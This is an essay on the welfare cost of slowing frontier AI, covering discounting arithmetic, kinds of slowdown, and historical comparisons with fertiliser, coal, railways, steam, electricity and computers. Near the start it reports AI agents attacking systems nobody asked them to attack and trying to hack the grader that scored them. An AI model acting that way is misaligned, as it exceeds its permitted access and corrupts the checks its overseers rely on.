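# Would slowing AI harm human welfare? The cost of delay, and AI's benefits compared with those of earlier general-purpose technologies

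## What slowing AI means and how the cost of delay is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Proposals to slow its development come mostly from people who fear that very capable systems could escape human control, or that criminals and terrorists could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents argue that people would miss out on AI's benefits in the meantime. If a medicine arrives two years late, it can't help the patients who die in those two years, and if incomes rise later, people are poorer until then. How much a slowdown would reduce welfare depends on what slows, for how long, and how much good AI would have done in that time.

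### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also wrote there that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He has personal reasons to dislike delay, because his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

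Two developments had nonetheless persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on safety.

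Amodei calls the remedy "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) without stopping it. Employees of the leading labs had already used the word in July, when they signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories wanted the means to slow down and had not called for a stop or a pause. They also acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

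The September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give employee-level access to outside evaluators, who could check whether the companies keep their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

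In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, the embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks; pretraining is the long first stage of training.

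Critics of slowing AI argue that delay has victims too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) reversed the title of a well-known book on AI risk to read "if no one builds it, everyone dies." Wolajacy expects a pause to scare off investors and bring on a long AI winter. Pethokoukis (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticized calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, he attributed them to an aversion to the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. By contrast, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asked why a company that is winning the race should help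 set its speed.

Amodei had not proposed a pause or a ban. The November essay describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Much of the disagreement about how much harm slowing AI would do comes from people using "slowing" to mean different things.

### Five kinds of slowdown

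Under pacing, everyone keeps the models they already have, and better ones still arrive, but later. If the frontier advances at half its former speed for two years and then returns to full speed, it ends up one year behind where it would have been. That year is the research delay, which is how much later AI reaches a given capability because of a slowdown. The benefit delay is how much later people receive the gains from that capability, and it may differ from the research delay.

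A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. Existing models stay in use. Companies can keep building products with them, and hospitals, schools and offices can keep learning what they are good for, so some of the benefits keep growing during the pause.

A permanent ban has no end date, but its scope can vary. The version that Pethokoukis attacked would forbid superintelligence and leave today's chatbots alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes the extreme case as an indefinite shutdown of basically all AI development, perhaps with exceptions for applications that are almost certainly benign. Whether people could keep using existing models during such a shutdown would depend on how legislators drafted the ban.

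Limits on deployment let a company train any model it likes but bar it from releasing the model, or allow release only for certain uses. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises a proposal of this type that Amodei made in June 2026, under which outside testers would examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power, much as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, and the government could block unsafe releases. A rule like this can cause a benefit delay with no research delay, because the better model exists but the public can't use it. It is also the kind of limit that can most easily take away something people already have, if a regulator withdraws a model or bars it from, say, giving medical advice.

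One way to slow AI is to limit data centres, the buildings full of computers on which it runs. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cutting the supply of computing power among many possible ways to slow down. Existing models stay in use under such limits, but they may become more expensive or slower to access. Data centres both train new models and answer requests from people using existing ones, so a shortage can raise prices or lengthen queues for services that nobody meant to restrict.

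The effects of a slowdown also depend on how many developers take part. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by many together. A company with a lead can use it to do safety work, or it can drop out of the race entirely. In either case its rivals carry on, so users can switch to them and lose little, and the world gains little extra time. The large losses from delay, and most of the possible gains, come from slowdowns that bind all the leading developers.

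### Which AI, and which yardstick of welfare

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of cognitive task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. Whether it is becoming a general-purpose technology depends on its effects on the economy. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms.

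The 2026 pacing proposals concern frontier AI, which is general-purpose. They would hardly affect someone training a modest system to read mammograms. Grace even counts moving people and money from risky AI work to other projects as a form of slowing, and such a shift could bring some benefits of narrow AI sooner.

Economists and health researchers measure welfare in several ways, and whether delay harms welfare can depend on the measure used. Income, usually national output per person, is the easiest to find in statistics, but it leaves out whatever people get without paying. Consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, fills part of that gap. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot has a surplus of $30 if it costs $20 and $50 if it is free, although the free use may add almost nothing to measured income.

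Measuring health gains requires separate units. Counting lives saved is simple, but it ignores how long each death is postponed, which is sixty years for a small child and perhaps two for a very old patient. Healthy life-years account for this difference. A year in full health counts as one and a year of illness as a fraction of one, so a treatment that gives a patient five more years at four-fifths of full health yields four healthy life-years. These health measures overlap with the economic ones. A new drug's benefits appear in the maker's sales, the patients' surplus and their extra years of life, so adding the three together would count part of the same benefit more than once.

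### The arithmetic of delay

Let b(t) be the benefit that a technology brings in year t, in dollars or any other unit. Most economists count later benefits as worth less than earlier ones, at a yearly rate *r*, the discount rate. The value today of the whole stream is the sum of all the yearly benefits, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

V = ∫ b(t) e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 onwards.

Now let every benefit arrive *d* years late. What people would have had in year t they get in year t + d, so each item shrinks by a further factor e^(−rd), the same for all of them. The delayed stream is worth e^(−rd) V, and the loss is

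loss = (1 − e^(−rd)) V.

The shape of b(t) has dropped out. Benefits may come in a rush or build up over a century, and as long as the total V is finite, a delay of given length costs the same fraction of it. At a discount rate of 3%, one year of delay costs about 3% of V and ten years about 26%. For short delays the loss is close to *r* times *d*. Other rates give other fractions:

| Discount rate | 1 year late | 2 years late | 5 years late | 10 years late |
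|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| 7% | 6.8% | 13.1% | 29.5% | 50.3% |

At 3% a year, Amodei's "extra year or two" would thus reduce the value of everything that arrives late by 3 to 6%. Anthropic's six weeks would reduce it by about a third of 1%, but only if one company's wait delayed the whole world's benefits by the same six weeks, which is very unlikely. A small fraction of an enormous V can still be enormous, so anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine and growth should expect even a short general delay to cause a large loss in absolute terms.

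Many people think it wrong to discount lives, that is, to hold that a death next year matters less than a death today. Without discounting, if a technology will eventually save N lives a year and its whole path is delayed by *d* years, the total loss is *d* times N lives. For example, if a hypothetical technology builds up evenly over twenty years until it saves a million lives a year, a one-year delay means it saves 50,000 fewer people in nearly every year of the build-up. That adds up to a million deaths spread over two decades, only a few of them in the year of the delay itself.

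The two formulas can make the same delay look very different. A three per cent loss sounds small, but a patient who dies during the year of delay loses everything the treatment would have given them. Grace notes that a slightly later arrival is fine for future generations, but that people alive now might die just before a cure arrives. She suspects that this is an unspoken reason some people are reluctant to slow down. Carlsmith, who favours being able to restrain AI, also accepts that delay could harm people alive today.

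### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Anyone who uses these formulas assumes that the benefits are real. V should be the difference between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it. If chemists would have found a drug three years later by older methods, V should include only three years of that drug's benefits. The calculation should also include harms such as lost jobs, fraud and cyberattacks, since slowing AI would delay those too, which is a benefit.

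The calculation also assumes that a delay postpones all of AI's benefits. Under most of the proposals, though, existing models stay in use and narrow AI continues. If only 40% of V depends on new frontier models, a one-year delay at 3% loses about 1.2% of V. The loss is smaller still if hospitals, regulators and firms would have needed that year anyway before they could use the new models.

The calculation also depends on the delay ending on schedule. A permanent ban would lose all of V, or all of the part that depends on the banned systems, so wolajacy's fear of an AI winter matters a great deal if it is right. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of never ending, the expected loss, at 3%, would rise from 3% of V to nearly 13%, mostly because of that chance. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the chance is low because people are unlikely to forget about a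 technology that promises so much. Both writers rely mostly on judgement, and the estimate of this probability can matter more than whether the pause lasts one year or two.

The two camps disagree most about the assumption that nothing is gained by waiting. Amodei argues that waiting would now be useful. He thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time, since the models of that day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He says current models are good material for such research. If the delay lowers catastrophe risk (the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control), it protects the same V that it reduces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off.

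Developing AI faster may not bring its benefits sooner. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), John Thornhill warned that a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. The formula compares a slowdown with uninterrupted progress. If the real alternative is a fast start followed by an accident and a harsh clampdown, a year of deliberate delay could postpone the benefits by less than a year, or bring some of them forward.

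## Whether AI is necessary in the way fertiliser and fossil energy became

Delaying a technology does most harm when people need it to stay alive. Nobody depended on artificial fertiliser or fuel at first, but billions of people would now starve without them. Supporters of slowing AI often point out that, by contrast, nobody would starve without AI. The history of fertiliser and fuel gives some idea of what makes a technology necessary, and of whether AI could become so.

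### How synthetic nitrogen came to feed about half the world

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but in an unreactive form that crops can't use. Farmers used to rely on manure, crop waste and legumes such as beans and clover, whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen from the air. Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and food production*, estimated that these methods could supply at most 120 to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, and only where crops grow all year round.

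In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on a way to make ammonia, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, by reacting hydrogen with nitrogen from the air. Carl Bosch had turned it into an industrial process by 1913, but most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1950. Early in the twentieth century, Chinese farms got about 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from manure and legumes, and fed about 5.5 people per hectare. By the time Smil wrote, they were applying nearly 200 kilograms of manufactured nitrogen per hectare and feeding more than 10 people, on a better diet.

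To estimate how many people depend on the process, Smil started from 1900, when farmers used almost no fertiliser. They fed 1.625 billion people from about 850 million hectares, or 1.9 people per hectare. By the late 1990s the world had about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. At the yields of 1900 that land would feed about 2.9 billion people, and food from grazing and fishing would raise this to about 3.2 billion. That is roughly half of the six billion people then alive, and they would have to eat a mostly vegetarian diet. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farming would feed only 2.4 billion people, or 40% of the population.

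Smil's best-known figure, that the process provides the means of survival for about 40% of humanity, comes from a separate calculation. Synthetic fertiliser supplied about half of the nitrogen that crops received in the mid-1990s. Crops supplied about 85% of the nitrogen in people's food, directly or through animal feed. Multiplying the two shares gives about 40%.

Smil's comparison holds yields at their 1900 level, but breeders and engineers would have improved farming somewhat even without extra nitrogen. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, allowed for this by assuming other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000.

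| Estimate | Share of humanity that farmers could feed without synthetic nitrogen | Share that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Smil, from the nitrogen in food, mid-1990s | about 60% | about 40% |
| Smil, yields of 1900, mostly vegetarian diet | about 50% | about 50% |
| Smil, yields of 1900, diet of the 1990s | about 40% | about 60% |
| Erisman, for 2000 | 56% | 44% |
| Erisman, for 2008 | 52% | 48% |

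More recently, Rosa and Gabrielli (2023) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed about 3.8 billion people in 2019, again roughly half the world's population. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) cites this estimate as a reason to hold the share at 48% for every year since 2008, so the rise in its totals since then reflects only population growth.

"About half" is a reasonable summary, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50% instead of 20%, only about 30% of the world's people would have depended on synthetic nitrogen in 2000. The estimates also hold the area of farmland fixed. Without fertiliser, farmers would probably have ploughed up more forest and grassland, which would have fed more people and destroyed more wildlife.

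The need for fertiliser also depends on diet. Smil calculated that rich countries used about 35% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, much of it for meat and exports, and that they could cut their use by half, or even two-thirds, and still eat adequately. That would save around a fifth of world use. For at least a third of humanity, however, fertiliser made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet.

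Older sources of nitrogen could not have filled the gap. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), legumes in western Europe yielded less than half as much as staple cereals in the late nineteenth century, and people tend to eat fewer of them as they get richer. Manure only recycles nitrogen that is already on the farm, and much of today's manure comes from animals that ate fertilised crops. Chemists had other ways to capture nitrogen from the air, though Erisman describes them as inefficient and expensive. If Haber had failed, someone might have improved one of them, so the estimates are a better measure of how much people need synthetic nitrogen than of how much they owe to Haber.

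### Coal and the land it replaced

Before people burned coal on a large scale, they got most of their energy from plants. Wood gave heat, and food and fodder powered the muscles of people and animals. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calculated how much woodland would have given the same heat as the coal mined. An acre of woodland, cut no faster than it regrows, yields about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. The coal mined in 1750 therefore gave as much heat as 4.3 million acres of woodland, or 13% of the country's land. By 1800 the equivalent area was 35% of the country's land, which would have left too little for food and fodder, and by 1850 it was 150%.

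Wrigley thinks coal kept growth from stalling once the land could supply no more energy. He doesn't think it started the Industrial Revolution, as early textile makers relied mostly on human muscle and water wheels. In an article for VoxEU, he noted that the English population more than quintupled between 1561 and 1851, and that the energy available per person also quintupled. Without coal, energy per person would have fallen slightly.

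Warde (2025) argues in *The rise of coal* that the English turned to coal because it was cheaper to dig up and transport, not because they were running out of trees. The supply of firewood kept growing slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century. The English came to need coal only later, when the population and industry had outgrown what the woods could provide. By 1800 the country used around ten times as much coal as wood, and woods covered about a tenth of the land, so replacing the coal with wood would have taken the whole of England. Warde's estimate of the land required is about three times Wrigley's for the same date, which shows how uncertain the fuel yield of woodland is.

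Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, object that England could have imported its fuel. If the coal had been in the Netherlands or Ireland, the extra shipping would have cost about 3.9% of English GDP. They also consider a Europe with no coal, where wood from the Baltic and Canada could have heated English homes at about twice the price. This would have cost no more than about 2% of GDP in the 1860s. Supplying industry with as much energy as before would have cost at least another 4%, though Clark and Jacks expect that iron-making would have moved abroad instead. They admit that this last part is speculative.

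Other researchers find much larger effects. Otojanov's *Energy Transitions, Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* uses a model in which cheap coal also encourages people to invent machines that burn it. In that model, British income per head in 1849 would have been 53% of its actual level without coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke's *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021) finds that European cities near coalfields grew no faster than others between 1300 and 1750, but substantially faster between 1750 and 1900. In an earlier working paper, they attributed around 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to coal, although some of the people who moved to coal towns might otherwise have lived in other cities.

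All of this concerns how rich and populous Britain would have become if it had never had coal. Losing fossil fuels suddenly today would be far worse. Tractors, lorries and ships run on oil, and most ammonia factories get their hydrogen from natural gas or coal. In many countries, fossil-fuelled power stations drive the pumps that bring clean water and carry sewage away. Cities would run short of food within days or weeks, and cholera and other waterborne diseases would spread. Yet countries are replacing fossil fuels with solar, wind and nuclear power without such disasters, because they are doing it gradually.

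### A test of necessity

These histories suggest three questions to ask about any technology:

- Would people die if it disappeared now?
- Is there a substitute that could do the same work in time?
- Could the population have grown to its present size without it?

For synthetic nitrogen, the answers are yes, only in part, and almost certainly not. The answers for fossil energy are much the same, except that its substitutes are improving quickly.

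Whether synthetic fertiliser was necessary depends on the date. Closing the first ammonia factory in 1913 would have starved hardly anyone, but by 2000 closing all of them would have caused the worst famine in history. Never having a technology is very different from losing it after coming to depend on it. Erisman estimates that nitrogen fertiliser has supported about 4 billion births since 1908, or 42% of the total. If nobody had ever made it, there would have been more hunger in the twentieth century, but most of those 4 billion people would never have been born, whereas stopping production tomorrow would kill people who are already alive.

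The test mainly shows how dangerous it would be to take a technology away, so a technology can be unnecessary by this test and still save many lives. Penicillin in 1935 was not necessary by any of the three questions, because no patient relied on it yet and the world's population had grown to about two billion without it. But patients were dying of infections it could have cured, and more died with each year of delay. Researchers estimate that delaying the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, would also have killed many people.

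### AI today, and an economy that depends on it

General-purpose AI is not currently necessary in the way that fertiliser and fossil energy are. The United Nations estimated that the world's population reached eight billion in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the population grew to that size without AI chatbots. Most people who now use AI to write programs, translate documents or look up symptoms did these things in other ways a few years ago, and could do so again, more slowly and at greater expense.

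A sudden withdrawal of AI might still cause some deaths. Someone with no doctor nearby might not learn that their chest pain is urgent, and a hospital that uses narrow AI to decide which scans to read first would have to go back to its old routine. The harm would be closer to losing a useful diagnostic test than to losing fertiliser. Neither pacing nor a pause would involve such a withdrawal.

AI could become necessary in the same way as coal. People in England bought coal because it was cheap, without anyone deciding that the country should depend on it, and the population later grew too large to go back to wood. If AI systems came to plan food deliveries, balance power grids and run much of the work of hospitals because they cost less than staff, employers would stop training people for these jobs, and after a generation few would know how to do them. An ageing country might also rely on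 robots to care for old people. Suddenly withdrawing AI could then kill many people, and training human replacements would take years.

People who fear AI can argue that stopping is easiest before anyone depends on it, so if the world may ever need to stop, it should be able to do so early. Those who expect AI to be safe can answer that depending on coal and fertiliser was worth it for most people, and that an eighteenth-century government would have been wrong to forbid coal just because its citizens might come to need it. I find neither argument decisive, but the first is a good reason to keep some trained people and older systems in reserve.

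Some people go further and say that humanity is likely to perish or decline without advanced AI. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that disputes such claims, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the alternative to making AI go well is to wait for an asteroid. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that without AI we will more likely than not be dead or on our way to becoming like Venezuela within a century. Alexander's estimate combines extinction with economic decline, two very different outcomes. Asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity strike many millions of years apart, so they are no reason to avoid a delay of a year or two.

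### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues from economic growth rather than survival. Advocates of a pause often say they support technology and growth in general, with AI the only exception. Barnett thinks this will become harder to believe as AI accounts for more of that growth. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour makes economies grow at least ten times faster, and AI would then produce nearly all innovation. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but stopping it would have threatened progress in most of the others.

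Nobody needed electricity to survive in 1880. Companies were only beginning to sell it, mostly for lighting, and homes and hotels already had gas lamps. Pausing its development then would have done most of its harm decades later, by delaying the factories, appliances and inventions that came to rely on electric power.

Britain went through something like a slowdown of electricity in the 1880s. In 1882, 39 British electrical ventures raised £2.2 million, far more than companies in any other country had raised (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025, *The False Start*). That year Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, which put local authorities in charge of regulating supply. In February 1888 a member of Parliament asked why so little had happened since. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the minister replied that companies had received 59 orders and five licences under the Act,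 but his department knew of nobody using these powers.

Kennedy and Delargy blame Britain's slow electrification mainly on a stock-market crash, though they also find that the Act inhibited investment, with important exceptions. The leading company, Anglo-American Brush, paid out its cash to shareholders and directors in the summer of 1882, then demanded more money from its shareholders in December. Investors lost confidence, and the surviving engineering firms could no longer raise much money. When electrification began in earnest after 1888, Britain had few strong firms to supply the equipment, and the process was slow and expensive.

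This episode gives Barnett some support. The damage outlasted the slowdown, because engineers lost years in which they might have learned to build better equipment. The simple formula for delay would miss this kind of loss. But Britain fell behind while the United States and Germany carried on, so part of its loss was business that went to foreign rivals. An agreement that slowed every country equally would not cause that part of the loss.

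The loss also depends heavily on the length of the pause. Under that formula, the world would have lost only a small share of electricity's benefits by pausing it for two years in 1880, but all of them by banning it permanently. Barnett's comparison is therefore a strong objection to stopping AI permanently but a much weaker one to slowing it. It also relies on a forecast that AI will produce nearly all growth, which it does not yet do.

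### Falling research productivity and shrinking populations

The strongest argument that AI is becoming necessary is that economic growth may eventually stop without it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared American productivity growth with the amount of research behind it. Research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster. Each researcher's contribution to productivity growth had therefore fallen by about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

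If each researcher achieves less every year, growth continues only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. That can't go on for ever if the population shrinks, and in most rich countries women already have fewer than two children on average. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what would follow. In a simple version of his model, *A* is productivity and *L* is the number of researchers, who make up a fixed share of the population. Then

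growth rate of A = αL / A^β,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that the population, and *L* with it, shrinks at a yearly rate *n*. There is then a limit to the amount of research that people will ever do. If *n* is 1%, all future research adds up to about 100 years of work by today's researchers. Productivity rises towards a ceiling:

highest A / present A = (1 + βg/n)^(1/β),

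where *g* is the present growth rate of productivity. Bloom's figures imply a β of about 3. If productivity is growing by 1% a year and the population is shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times the present level.

AI that could do research would remove this ceiling, because the amount of research would no longer depend on how many children people have. Jones mentions this possibility. AI would let growth continue despite a shortage of human researchers, roughly as coal, in Wrigley's account, let it continue despite a shortage of land.

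However, people in this model never become poorer. Productivity levels off 59% above today's level, and the population shrinks because couples have fewer children, without anyone dying earlier. The model leaves out some problems of an ageing society, such as having fewer workers to support each pensioner. Slower research would also mean fewer new medicines, so some patients would die of diseases that more researchers could have cured, as patients did before penicillin. The argument is good evidence that people may need AI for living standards to keep rising for centuries, but it doesn't show that they need AI to stay alive or to maintain their current standard of living.

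It also gives little reason to fear a short delay. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected the world's population to peak in the 2080s, although some countries that do a lot of research, such as China and Japan, are already shrinking. If AI systems that can do research arrived in 2030 instead of 2028, the world would have two more years of slow growth but would still have those systems half a century before the peak. But a permanent ban on them could leave the ceiling in place.

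## How steam, electricity and computers raised living standards

Steam engines, electric motors and computers account for a good part of the difference between living standards in 1800 and today, though for decades after each invention most people lived much as before. Economic historians have estimated how much each technology added to incomes and how long that took, and their figures are the usual benchmark for AI.

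### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. They used the term "innovational complementarities" for the way such a technology prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved some energy but brought larger gains when engineers used it to design more efficient factories.

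Each new use also enlarges the market for motors, which gives their makers a reason to improve them, and better motors make further uses possible. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought this cycle would move too slowly if left to markets, because a motor company earns only the price of its motors while its customers keep much of the gain from better factories. Sales of a general-purpose technology are therefore a poor guide to how much people would lose if it were delayed.

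David and Wright worry that economists use the label "general-purpose technology" too freely. Published lists include lasers and the factory system, and one historian has added chemical engineering. The label doesn't show how much a technology is worth, which economists measure in two main ways.

### Social saving and the American railways

The social saving of a technology is the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best one:

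social saving = (unit cost by the old method − unit cost by the new method) × quantity.

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much railways saved the American economy. Most of his colleagues considered them indispensable to the country's growth. Fogel took the farm products that railways carried in 1890 and calculated the cost of sending them by river, canal and wagon instead. Boats were cheap but slow, and canals froze in winter, so he included the cost of lost cargo, larger stocks and longer wagon journeys to reach the water. The saving came to about 2.7% of national output for farm products, and he thought it was below 5% for all freight. The American economy was growing by roughly 4% a year, so without railways it would have been about a year behind. Fogel concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century" (quoted in Crafts,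 2001, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*).

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) used land values to measure the benefits of railways. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated each American county's access to markets from the cheapest freight routes to every other county. As railways spread between 1870 and 1890, a 1% improvement in access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 1.1%. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64%, or by 60% in the version published in 2016. Fogel had argued that Americans would have dug more canals without railways. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that feasible canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%.

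The 60% fall in land prices and Fogel's 2.7% represent similar losses. The price of land reflects many years of future income, and the yearly income lost in Donaldson and Hornbeck's calculation is a little over 3% of national output. Both estimates cover only farming. The gains are much larger when economists include manufacturing, because cheap transport allowed factories to expand in places where an extra dollar of labour and materials produced well over a dollar's worth of goods.

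Social saving can overstate the loss, because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at higher prices, or understate it, because it leaves out industries that would never have started without the technology. It is useful for the question of delay because it compares a technology with a realistic substitute.

### Growth accounting

With the other method, growth accounting, economists divide the growth of output per worker between extra equipment and better use of it:

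growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + growth of A.

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and *A* is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. For a single technology the formula becomes

contribution = s × k + w × a,

where *s* is the share of national income earned by that technology's equipment, *k* is the yearly growth of that equipment per worker, *w* is the size of the industry that supplies it relative to the economy, and *a* is the productivity growth of that industry.

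*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) applies this method to Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, stationary steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts based the second term on social saving, the money saved because steam power became cheaper. A year's use of one horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at constant prices. On the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds another 0.05 points a year. Railways contributed 0.07, so steam as a whole added 0.21 points a year.

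*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) gives comparable US figures for electricity and for computers, which here include software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to yearly growth of output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
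| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computers, US | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Spillovers, the gains that factories made from electricity beyond what their electrical equipment earned, are hard to measure. In 2001 Crafts put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 points, most of it from spillovers. The lower figure uses estimates from *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), which found that American productivity had grown more slowly in those decades than economists had thought. Steam's figure for 1870–1910 was revised up, to 0.31 in the 2021 article.

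Computers lead partly because of how their contribution is measured. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but the estimates for steam and electricity include no such adjustment. Crafts estimated that adjusting for quality adds a little under 0.2 points to the contribution of computers. Without that adjustment, the contribution of computers before 1995 would still be far larger than that of steam, but roughly equal to his older, higher estimate for electricity.

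### How a transforming technology can add so little each year

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric generators.

The formula explains much of this. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in 1800–1830, as fast as in 1870–1910. But income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income in the earlier period, so the same growth added 0.02 percentage points a year, compared with 0.09 in the later period. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services hardly used it. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so early.

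Other inventions were raising productivity at the same time. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, communications and entertainment together produced 38% of the growth in American total factor productivity between 1899 and 1941. The rest came from less famous improvements across the economy.

Added together, the small yearly contributions in the table come to about 20% of output per worker for steam between 1830 and 1910, 8% for electricity between 1899 and 1941 (with spillovers), and 35% for computers between 1974 and 2012.

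The same calculations give a rough cost of delay. If a technology arrives and spreads one year later, output in any given year is lower by about as much as the technology would have added that year. These losses would have totalled about 8% of one year's output for electricity, spread over four decades, and about 35% for computers. Unlike social saving, these figures don't subtract what people would have gained by investing in something else, so they overstate the loss in that respect. They also omit most benefits that have no price.

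### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

The gains from each technology were delayed for different reasons. Steam's gains depended mostly on better engines. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, but they became economical in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the 1840s. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and the largest effect on growth at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity.

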